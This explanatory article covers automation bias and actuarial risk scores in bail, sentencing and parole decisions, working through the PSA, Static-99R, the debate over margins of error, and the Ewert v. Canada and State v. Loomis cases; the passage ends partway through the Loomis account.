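# Automation bias and statistical risk scores in courts and tribunals

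## What automation bias is and how a score becomes a decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately weighing other available information. Much of the early research on it used simulated cockpits. It now matters to lawyers too, because many courts receive statistical predictions about the people who appear before them. The predictions come from a risk assessment instrument, a formula or scored questionnaire that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new offence or a missed court date. Judges see the result when they set bail or pass sentence. Parole boards and immigration authorities also use such instruments, and tribunals decide some of these cases. A tribunal decides legal questions in one field, such as immigration or social security, outside the ordinary courts, usually under simpler procedures and often with members who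 are not judges.

The law usually treats the score as advice, and the official who makes the decision can disagree with it. But if officials stop looking for reasons to disagree, the score settles the outcome in practice and becomes a de facto decision.

### From questionnaire to order

Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old man for burglary. Typically, an officer interviews him, reads his record and fills in a form about his age, earlier convictions, missed court dates and work. Each answer earns points. The instrument's designers chose the points by studying people whom courts had released in the past, often with logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of the outcome being predicted. They then rounded the results so that a clerk could add them up. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges,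 reports that the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American bail instrument, appear to have been weighted this way. Most instruments in use are about this simple. The review found only one working system that used advanced machine learning, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board.

Say the man gets 7 points. Of every 100 people with 7 points in the historical data, police arrested 45 again within two years, so his probability of rearrest is 45%. The agency has set the cut-off between risk categories at the score that corresponds to 40%, so his category is "high". A probation officer puts the category into a report, perhaps with a recommendation to detain him. The judge reads the report, hears the lawyers and signs an order.

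The power to influence or depart from the score differed at each step. The interviewer had some discretion, since somebody has to decide whether casual work counts as a job. Nobody in the courthouse could change the weights. The agency or the designer sets the cut-off, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that this is a normative choice, because no statistic can settle whether a 35% risk is "high". The probation officer may have had the power to override the instrument, meaning to depart from its recommendation, though some agencies require a superior's consent. The judge had the widest legal power but could see the least of the earlier steps, having received only a risk label that is the same for a man at 45% and a man at 80%.

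*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a score becomes a decision in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible neglect. For each child, two statistical models estimate the chance of a later removal from home and the chance of another call. Software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest one. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the label "mandatory screen-in" appears. The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval, which is not needed to follow the label.

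Discretion can also move to another stage of the process, where a study of judges alone would miss it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a large police department and a criminal court. Staff resisted the tools, and where they used them, discretion tended to shift to less visible and less accountable parts of the work.

### How good a score is

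Whether officials should follow a score depends partly on how often it is right, and "right" has several meanings. Suppose an instrument sorts 100 people into two categories and the court releases all of them, so everyone's later conduct is known.

| | High category | Low category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 20 | 10 (false negatives) | 30 |
| Do not reoffend | 20 (false positives) | 50 | 70 |
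| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate, which is how often the predicted event happens in the whole group, is 30%. The instrument sorts 70 of the 100 people correctly, the same number as calling everyone "low" would. Accuracy in this sense is a poor guide whenever the event is uncommon. The two kinds of error are more informative. The 20 false positives are people in the high category who do not reoffend, and they make up half of that category. The 10 false negatives are people in the low category who do reoffend. Lowering the cut-off would move some of those 10 into the high category, but it would also produce more false positives.

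The errors depend on the cut-off, so researchers often prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which does not. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It can be roughly calculated from the two categories in the table. Pairing each of the 30 reoffenders with each of the 70 others gives 2,100 pairs. In 1,000 of them (20 × 50), the reoffender is in the higher category. In 900, the two people share a category, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (1,000 + 450) / 2,100, or about 0.69. Real instruments have similar AUCs. In the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American bail instruments, and from 0.57 to 0.75 for nine sentencing instruments in the larger studies.

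AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an agency halved every predicted probability, the AUC would not change, although every prediction would now be wrong. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match the rates later observed. If the instrument's manual gives 50% for the high category and 17% for the low one, it is well calibrated for this group, since 20 of the 40 people rated high and 10 of the 60 rated low reoffended. Very few validation studies report calibration, although a judge would need it to know what "high" means.

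The same "high" label can also correspond to a different rate of reoffending in another court. Suppose the instrument is used where only 10 people in 100 reoffend, and it still catches two thirds of them and wrongly flags two sevenths of the rest. About 32 people would then be placed in the high category, and fewer than 7 of them would reoffend. The rate among people labelled high would be about one in five, down from one in two in the first court.

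If a judge detains a man because of his score, nobody will ever learn whether he would have offended if released. For people who are released, the recorded outcome is usually a new arrest or conviction, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do.

### The flight simulator

The classic demonstration of automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a needle entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid, a panel that announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events and give faulty directions,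 but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

On six of the 100 events, the aid displayed nothing when it should have displayed a prompt. This tested for omission errors, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other events, the aid displayed a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted. This tested for commission errors, which means following an automated recommendation that is wrong. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

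On average, the students underestimated the machine's reliability, putting it at around 82% when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so the errors seem to have had less to do with what students believed about the machine than with whose job they thought it was to check.

The aid was also useful, though summaries of the experiment tend to omit this. On the 88 events where it worked properly, aided students responded correctly 83 times and unaided students 72 times. Over all 100 events, the aided group responded correctly about 89 times and the unaided group about 84. The paper's main finding, that unaided students outperformed aided ones, holds only for the events on which the aid failed. An instrument can therefore improve decisions on average while causing errors that people would not have made without it.

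Experienced people make these errors too, not only students in a laboratory with little at stake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although five other fire indicators were available. Afterwards, the same pilots stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices, appears when several tasks compete for attention, and does not go away with simple practice.

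The students had a gauge that was always right. A judge has no such gauge, because the question is what somebody will do next year. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle find the truth, whereas the opposite failing has turned up mainly in predictions of future behaviour. If our burglar goes home and stays out of trouble, that does not make his 45% wrong, so a single outcome cannot reveal a commission error in court. A plain mistake in the inputs, such as another man's convictions on his form, can reveal one, as can a fact in the file that the official had but did not weigh.

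### What automation bias is not

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is giving an automated recommendation less weight than its accuracy deserves. It can do as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew rejected that output. Expertise seems to make algorithm aversion more likely. In experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Judges see themselves as professionals of this sort, so a finding about students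 may not carry over to them.

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to be drawn toward a number seen earlier. The number can come from a person as well as a machine, as when a prosecutor demands eight years, and experiments with professional judges have found the effect. An anchored judge may read the whole file and still end up too close to the first number, whereas a judge with automation bias gives the file too little consideration. The two can occur together and are hard for an observer to tell apart.

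Selective adherence means following a recommendation when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study from Maryland, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. A preference the judges already held would produce this pattern, but uniform deference to the official figure would not. Selective adherence is easy to miss in averages, because the cases in which officials follow the score and those in which they ignore it can together look like healthy independence.

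### How advice comes to settle the outcome

The law can lead a judge to follow a score even when the judge is paying attention. A statute can make the instrument's category the starting point, as Kentucky's did for bail, so that a judge follows it by default. A duty to justify departures has a similar effect. Following the recommendation may take only a signature, while departing from it takes a page of reasons, or a supervisor's approval as in Allegheny County. Both options are equally lawful, but departing takes more work, which matters when time is short.

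A heavy workload leaves an official less time for that page and for finding anything that contradicts the score. Researchers associate over-reliance with time pressure and complex tasks, among other conditions. The layout of the software matters too. If the screen opens with "high risk" and the interview notes are three clicks away, the official starts from the label and interprets the notes in light of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

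McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out how fear of blame can affect a judge's decision. Let *a* be the loss from jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the loss from releasing someone who offends or does not return to court. A judge who wants to minimize expected loss releases a defendant if the probability of the bad outcome is no higher than *a* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the threshold is 25%. Suppose the judge also faces a personal penalty *d*, but only for releasing a defendant the instrument recommended detaining who then offends or does not return. When the instrument recommends detention, the threshold drops to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*), which is about 17% with *d* = 2.

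Consider a defendant whose risk the judge puts at 20%, having already taken the recommendation into account. The judge would release him without the penalty but jails him with it, although the estimate of his risk is the same. This example comes from a model, not data, and the size of *d* is unknown, but the asymmetry behind it is real. A false negative can be identified and may reach the newspapers, while a false positive goes unseen because nobody can observe what the jailed defendant would have done outside. The same fear can affect the probation officer who writes the report. *Computer Says No* (2021), an article on responsibility in organisations, cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which suggests that people can shift blame more easily when they have delegated a task to a machine than to another person.

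If McLaughlin and Spiess are right, some of what looks like automation bias is a sensible response to a bad incentive, and teaching judges about statistics will not remove it. They propose that the software withhold its recommendation in borderline cases. Alberdi et al. (2009) object more broadly to the word "over-reliance" because several different mechanisms produce errors when people use computer support, and training, the favourite remedy, does not address all of them.

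Advice could determine court decisions long before courts used software. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are much less alarmed about risk scores, finding at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far, and frequent overrides. Nearly all of the evidence on risk scores comes from a few instruments in the United States, and it concerns judges more than the officials who prepare their files.

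### Why agreement is not reliance

Suppose an official's decisions match a tool's output in 78% of cases, a rate seen in the Netherlands. This share is called the agreement rate, and it counts every match, whatever the reason. A high agreement rate does not prove that the tool is deciding, because the official might have reached most of those answers alone. Reliance is the change in a decision caused by seeing the score, and measuring it requires knowing what the official would have done without the score.

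Officials can often agree with a tool even when they haven't seen its scores. If an official and a tool each call 80 people in 100 "low" and choose them at random, they will agree in 68 cases on average (64 where both say low and 4 where both say high). They will agree more often if they use the same facts, and they often seem to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites work by Dhami and Ayton, who accurately modeled British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used very few cues. A rule with only two factors gave the best fit for about three quarters of the participants. A tool that includes those factors will match many such decisions even if it has no influence on them.

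If an official would agree with a tool in 70% of cases without seeing its score, and agrees in 78% after seeing it, the score has raised agreement by only 8 percentage points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more exact measure. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the tool when the tool's answer differs from their own. In this example, they differ in 30 cases out of 100. If the official moves to the tool's answer in 8 of those cases and never moves away from it in the others, the level of reliance is 8 out of 30, or 27%. For a second official whose unaided agreement is 50%, the same 78% would imply a level of reliance of 28 out of 50, or 56%, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two officials.

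A low figure doesn't guarantee safety either, because the 8 people whose outcome changed may be the 8 about whom the tool was wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the loss from following the tool too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Most laboratory studies use a cruder test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions suit bail decisions less well than quizzes, because the correct answer in a bail case is known only months later or, for people in jail, never.

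Researchers can measure reliance by having an official record a judgment, see the score, and decide again. Kahn and colleagues did this with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion than similar members of the public. Laboratory studies with invented or historical defendants have also used this method. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. But asking for a first answer affects how much people rely on the score, because someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to stick to it, and the score can no longer be the first number they see.

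The alternative is to calculate the score in every case and show it in a random half. If decisions agree with the score in 78% of the cases where it is shown and 70% of the others, showing it raised agreement by 8 points. This design doesn't require judges to record a provisional view. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applied it to the PSA and real judges. The design measures only the net effect, so 10 decisions moving towards the score and 2 moving away look the same as 8 moving towards it and none away. The result is also specific to the tool tested. In simulations based on trial data, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes that judges respond less to a tool that is often wrong. Under that assumption, a trial with an inaccurate tool understates the effect that a better one would have. The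 most informative study would combine the two designs by showing the score at random and recording a provisional judgment in some of the cases where it appears.

A software fault in Allegheny County created a natural experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so for a time workers saw scores that differed from the ones the models should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the two sets of scores. The tool had clearly changed the workers' behaviour, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, and most of the wrong scores were only slightly off.

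## Static-99R: what a group's rate says about one person

Static-99R is a points scale for estimating whether a man who has committed a sexual offence will commit another. Evaluators can complete most of it from his file. Dutch probation officers use it for the reports they send to prosecutors and judges before sentencing. Under Oregon's administrative rule *Sex Offender Risk Assessment Methodology*, a state board uses the score to place men on one of three levels of the sex offender register. Experts also cite it in civil commitment cases, in which an American state asks a court to keep a man locked up after his sentence ends on the grounds that he is likely to offend again.

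Each of these decisions about one man uses a score based on evidence about other men. Group-to-individual inference means using a rate measured in a group to draw a conclusion about one of its members. Officials can get this inference wrong even when the scale works as intended.

### How the points add up

The scale has ten items, and the *Static-99R Coding Form* sets the points for each. In an invented example, a man leaves prison at 34. He has never lived with a partner. He has one earlier conviction for robbery and one for a sexual offence, and his current sentence is for sexually assaulting a woman he did not know.

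| Item | Possible points | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 (under 35), 0 (35 to 39), −1 (40 to 59), −3 (60 or over) | 1 |
| Never lived with a partner for two years | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Convicted of non-sexual violence along with the current offence | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sexual offences | 0 to 3 | 1 |
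| Long record of earlier sentences | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any conviction for a sexual offence without contact | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any victim outside the family | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any male victim | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | −3 to 12 | **6** |

The 2010 version of the coding form labels a total of 1 or less "low", 2 or 3 "moderate-low", 4 or 5 "moderate-high", and 6 or more "high". The developers have since moved to five numbered levels, but Dutch officers still use the four labels.

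The man in this example is therefore rated "high". If the prison released him a year later, at 35, he would score 5 and be rated "moderate-high", although nothing in his record would have changed. At 60 he would score 2, which is "moderate-low" on the form but "low" under Oregon's rules, where the lowest level includes scores up to 3.

Static-99R differs from the original Static-99, which dates from 2000, only in its age points. Helmus, Thornton and colleagues revised these in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) because offending of all kinds declines with age. The samples used to develop such scales consist mostly of younger men, so the scales tended to overestimate reoffending by older ones.

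The scale's developers looked for the facts most closely correlated with sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. The original data covered 1,086 men, of whom 272 reoffended. The data for the revised version came mainly from North America and dated from 1957 to 2007, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security on the algorithms that Dutch probation officers use.

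Researchers have also tested the scale on Dutch men who were in prison or care institutions between 1995 and 2002. The AUC was 0.74, but nobody checked calibration. The inspectorate points out that it is therefore unknown whether a Dutch man with 6 points belongs in the "high" or the "moderate-high" category.

The Static-99R was built to rank offenders by their relative risk, according to Public Safety Canada (2017), the ministry that publishes the coding rules. The *Static-99R Coding Rules* refer evaluators to a separate handbook for the reoffending rates. The developers update that handbook as new research comes in, so a man's score can stay the same while the reoffending rate attached to it changes.

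According to the California Megan's Law website, the state's public register of sex offenders, Static-99R does not apply to a man whose current offence is not sexual if he had spent more than ten years at liberty before his arrest without a sexual offence or any other serious or violent offence. Someone could still add up his points, and the total would not show that the scale does not apply to him.

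### Twenty men in a hundred

Suppose that 20 of 100 men with a given score reoffended within five years of release, and a court is now assessing another man with the same score.

The court may take 20% as its starting estimate if he resembles the men in the study and the evaluator counted his points correctly. It may also conclude that he belongs to a riskier group than men with a score at which only 5 in 100 reoffended. It should recognize, however, that because the study had only 100 men, the true rate for everyone with this score could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

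The court cannot conclude from the group's 20% rate that he will reoffend. Predicting that none of the 100 men would reoffend would be right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. The court also cannot conclude that his own risk is 20%, because the group's rate would be the same whether the men all had much the same risk or some were very dangerous and the rest hardly at all.

Imrey and Dawid (2015) distinguish individualized risk from individual risk in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. Individualized risk is the rate among people who share certain characteristics with the person of interest, while individual risk would also reflect everything that makes that person different from the others. Instruments produce only individualized risks. Imrey and Dawid blame much of the confusion on phrases such as "her risk", which assign the reference group's number to the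 offender.

The court may also know things that the scale ignores. If a stroke has left the man unable to walk, it would be silly to insist on 20%. But most case-specific facts are less dramatic than a stroke, and an official who adjusts the figure for every impression will soon be relying on unaided judgment again.

Even an accurate estimate of 20% does not determine what a court should do. Detaining all 100 men would prevent 20 from reoffending, but it would also lock up 80 who would not have reoffended. A 20% risk might be high enough to justify monthly meetings with a probation officer but far too low to justify indefinite detention. Some American commitment laws require a new offence to be more likely than not.

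### The same word at 20% and at 50%

A court that receives only the word "high" cannot reason this way. According to developers' figures cited by the inspectorate, a "high" score on Static-99R corresponds to a reoffending rate of 19.6% or more. The same probation officers use another instrument, OxRec, for reoffending in general, with quite different cut-offs.

| | Static-99R (sexual) | OxRec (violent) | OxRec (any offence) |
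|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | below 7.8% | below 10% | below 30% |
| Between | 7.8% to 19.6%, in two categories | 10% to 30% | 30% to 50% |
| "High" | from 19.6% | from 30% | from 50% |

A man with a 25% chance of committing another sexual offence is labelled "high" risk, but a man with a 25% chance of committing any offence is labelled "low". Officers see the percentages when they use the OxRec, although the inspectorate found that it had been miscalculating them since 2018. For Static-99R they see only the points and the label, and the inspectorate warns that they may misread the categories as a result. Comparison is harder still because the OxRec covers one or two years, while evaluators usually quote Static-99R rates for five years or more.

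The lower cut-off is defensible because sexual offences do grave harm, so a smaller chance of one may deserve the same attention as a larger chance of a theft. Most men convicted of sexual offences are also not caught committing another, and 20% is high compared with the rest of the group. But a label chosen for these reasons no longer describes probability alone. A judge who reads "high" as "will probably do it again" overestimates the chance. A judge who then gives extra weight to the seriousness of sexual crime may be counting it twice.

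### Words, percentages and frequencies

Experiments confirm that the wording matters even when the risk is identical. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act, 41% refused. The paper's explanation is that "20 out of every 100" makes people picture violent patients, while a percentage stays abstract.

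A risk estimate can also mislead when it gives only the probability of violence or only the probability of no violence. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (2011), Scurich and John found that participants generally chose to commit a person when told he had a 26% probability of violence, but generally chose to release him when told he had a 74% probability of no violence. The effect was largest for moderate risks, where the decision is closest.

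In *Same Score, Different Message*, Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) tested how jurors respond to Static-99R scores. They told 211 people who had reported for jury duty about an offender with either a low or a high score, presented as a category, a comparison with other offenders or a reoffending rate. The score had the most effect on how dangerous they thought he was when it was presented as a category.

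All three experiments used written cases with nothing at stake, and sitting judges may have learned to distrust such labels. But the clinicians in the first experiment were also professionals, and the phrasing nearly doubled their refusals. A sensible report would give the number who reoffended, the number who did not, and the period, which would make it harder to read a 20% rate as a verdict on one person.

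### The dispute over margins of error

In 2007, the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke published a much more radical objection. They argued that instruments such as Static-99 are so imprecise about individuals that the results are "virtually meaningless". Their case rests on the confidence interval, a range that a statistician calculates from a sample by a method that captures the true rate in, typically, 95% of samples. They used a standard formula that Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927:

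( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here *p* is the share of the sample who reoffended, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the original Static-99 data, 14 of the 107 men who scored 0 reoffended, or 13%. The formula gives an interval of 8% to 21% for the group. Hart, Michie and Cooke then kept *p* at 13%, set *n* to 1, and got an interval of 0% to 84%, which they presented as the margin of error for an individual. For the 20% in our example, the same step widens the interval from 13–29% to 1–87%. If that were right, a court could learn almost nothing from the score.

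Imrey and Dawid show that setting the formula's *n* to 1 for an individual is wrong, because *n* is the number of people whose outcomes have been observed. A sample of one man contains either no reoffenders or one, and cannot contain 0.13 of a reoffender. They call the resulting intervals "numerological rather than statistical".

The formula is also unreliable for samples this small. If one man is observed and does not reoffend, it gives an interval of 0% to 79%. If he does reoffend, it gives 21% to 100%. If his true risk is 20%, he will reoffend one time in five, and the interval will then exclude the true figure. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains his true risk only 80% of the time.

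Imrey and Dawid's most important objection would apply to any formula. Changing *n* cannot turn a statement about a group into a statement about one of its members, because the data contain no information about how the members differ. They demonstrate this with two imaginary populations, adapted here to our 20% rate. In population A, every man has a 20% risk. In population B, a fifth of the men are certain to reoffend and the others never will. Men picked at random from either population would be expected to reoffend at the same 20% rate, so that rate does not show how risk varies between individuals.

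| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Both reoffend | 4% | 4% |
| One reoffends | 32% | 32% |
| Neither reoffends | 64% | 64% |

The results from A and B would match at any sample size. A researcher who sees only one outcome per man therefore cannot tell which population he is studying, even though individual risks are identical in A and as different as possible in B. He would need repeated outcomes for the same men. Doctors can record these for migraines or epileptic seizures, but nobody can, or should, release a man repeatedly to see how often he attacks someone.

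Hart, Michie and Cooke revised their method in later papers, with no more success. Cooke and Michie borrowed a formula designed for continuous measurements, such as height, where individual values scatter around an average. Reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome, so it lacks the scatter the formula requires. Hart and Cooke later produced mathematically valid intervals, but these described the average rate among men with a particular score. The intervals were wide because the study had only 90 men, 16 of whom had reoffended, and more data would have narrowed them.

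The critics also argued that even the group intervals overlap so much that Static-99 separates only two levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid found four by fitting a single curve through all the scores, which narrowed the intervals. These narrower intervals are reliable only if risk rises steadily with the score, as the curve assumes. The curve puts the reoffending rate for men who scored 0 at between 5% and 10%, but 13% of them had reoffended.

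Imrey and Dawid are right about individual margins of error. The 0–84% interval is a mistake, and nobody should cite it in court. Nobody can tell from a score what one man will do, but this is true of every method of prediction, including a psychiatrist's opinion. The outcome can be uncertain even when the risk is known exactly. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails, yet nobody can predict the next flip. If someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, the police would hardly ignore that risk just because the outcome was uncertain.

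Imrey and Dawid argue that courts using good group rates will prevent more violence and lock up fewer harmless people over many decisions, even if nobody can ever identify who benefited. This is a reason for a government to adopt an instrument, but it is less obviously a reason that a judge can give to the man in the dock, who may accept the argument and still ask what it has to do with him. Imrey and Dawid acknowledge that societies often put other values ahead of accuracy. They also list objections that their mathematics does not address: two instruments may give different results for the same man, a scale may go out of date, and a rate measured in one community may not hold in another.

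### What an expert may tell the court

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, observe that scientists generalize while courts have to decide particular cases. Some judges let experts describe only the general research. Others let them apply it to the person in the case, and judges rarely explain their choice.

Faigman and colleagues propose separating framework evidence, which describes what research has found about a group, from diagnostic evidence, which applies it to the case at hand. In their example, a woman with breast cancer sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence, testifying that, according to research, the best age for a mammogram is between 40 and 50. Another gives diagnostic evidence, testifying that, in his experience with hundreds of patients, this woman should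 have had one at 35. The court should ask different questions before admitting the second expert's testimony.

The Static-99R statement "20 of 100 men with this score reoffended" is framework evidence, which a court can test by asking about samples and calibration. Establishing that a particular man has 6 points is a modest diagnostic step that his lawyer can check against the file. Concluding that he is dangerous is a much larger step, which the group data don't support without further evidence about him. The label "high risk" makes the two easy to confuse because it describes a group's rate but sounds like a finding about one person.

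A judge can use the distinction to identify which parts of an expert's evidence still need support. It doesn't resolve the objection that a court should not use group data against an individual at all, which Eric Loomis later raised against his sentence in Wisconsin. Faigman and colleagues wrote mainly about jury trials, and they note that judges sitting without a jury have more freedom to admit questionable evidence. Sentencing and parole decisions usually involve no jury, so the screening of evidence is likely to be weakest where officials use risk scores most.

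### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert, who belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He objected to five instruments that the Correctional Service of Canada, the federal prison service, used to assess prisoners: Static-99, a psychopathy checklist, two scales for violent reoffending and a rating scale used in sex offender treatment. Researchers had developed and tested the instruments mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for people like him.

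Ewert first complained about the instruments in April 2000. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the prison service acknowledged open questions and promised to get an independent opinion, but never did. It closed his complaint more than five years later, saying that a review was under way, and kept using the instruments.

At the trial, Ewert's expert was Stephen Hart, the psychologist who had attacked the instruments' margins of error. This time he persuaded the judge with a different argument, that cultural differences probably made the instruments less reliable for Indigenous prisoners to some degree. He could not say how much, and thought the bias might be tolerable or profound. Marnie Rice testified for the government that the instruments were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the judge gave her evidence little weight. He also found that scores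 from some of the instruments had been a factor in decisions about Ewert's security level, temporary absences and parole.

The case depended on a statute that requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this covered only record-keeping, and that "accurate" was the wrong word for a statistical score. Seven of the nine judges disagreed. They reasoned that if the service valued these instruments because they could be scientifically validated, there was more reason to require it to check them. It was enough that the service had known of credible doubts about the scores for years, could have investigated them and had done nothing. Ewert did not have to prove that the scores were wrong.

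All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that the practice was arbitrary, he had to prove that using the scores for Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting reoffending, and he could not do so because Hart was uncertain how large the bias was. His equality claim failed for a similar reason, since the evidence established a risk that the instruments were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners but not that they overestimated the danger. The two dissenting judges thought that the statute was about record-keeping and that Ewert should have challenged individual decisions instead.

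The Supreme Court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not find the instruments biased or ban them. To keep using them, the service would at least have to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might then have to qualify their use or stop using them.

Ewert later wrote a chapter about the case and, in its title, accused the prison service of the "fallacy of division", the error of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part (Ewert, in *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*). The court's objection was narrower. It objected to using rates from one group for members of another without checking, which is one of the objections that Imrey and Dawid regard as legitimate. It did not object to using group rates for individuals as such.

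A recommendation for 2019–20, reproduced by Indigenous Watchdog, still called on the prison service to respond publicly to the ruling and to commission outside research on all its instruments. Eventually, Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* concluded that there was enough evidence to justify using Static-99R to assess Indigenous people's risk of sexual reoffending, but did not conclude the same about Static-2002R, a related scale. The ministry has a stake in the answer, as three of the four researchers who produced Static-99R worked there in 2011. However, the same four had also revised Static-2002R, and the fact that the ministry did not endorse that scale counts in its favour. The approval covers the successor to only one of the five instruments that Ewert had challenged.

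## State v. Loomis: COMPAS at sentencing and the written warning

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, at sentencing, as long as the report containing the scores also lists their weaknesses. Two years later, Canada's Supreme Court responded to a similar complaint by telling a prison service to check its instruments. Researchers have since tested whether a list of weaknesses changes decisions, although they tested it on lay people.

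### The case

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024) explains that each score compares the person with a norm group, such as other people on probation. An 8 therefore means that the person ranks above about 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. The manual labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

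Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when sentencing him for the remaining two.

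The presentence report included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and warned against using them to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor cited all three scores as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history under supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which in his view suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He imposed two consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

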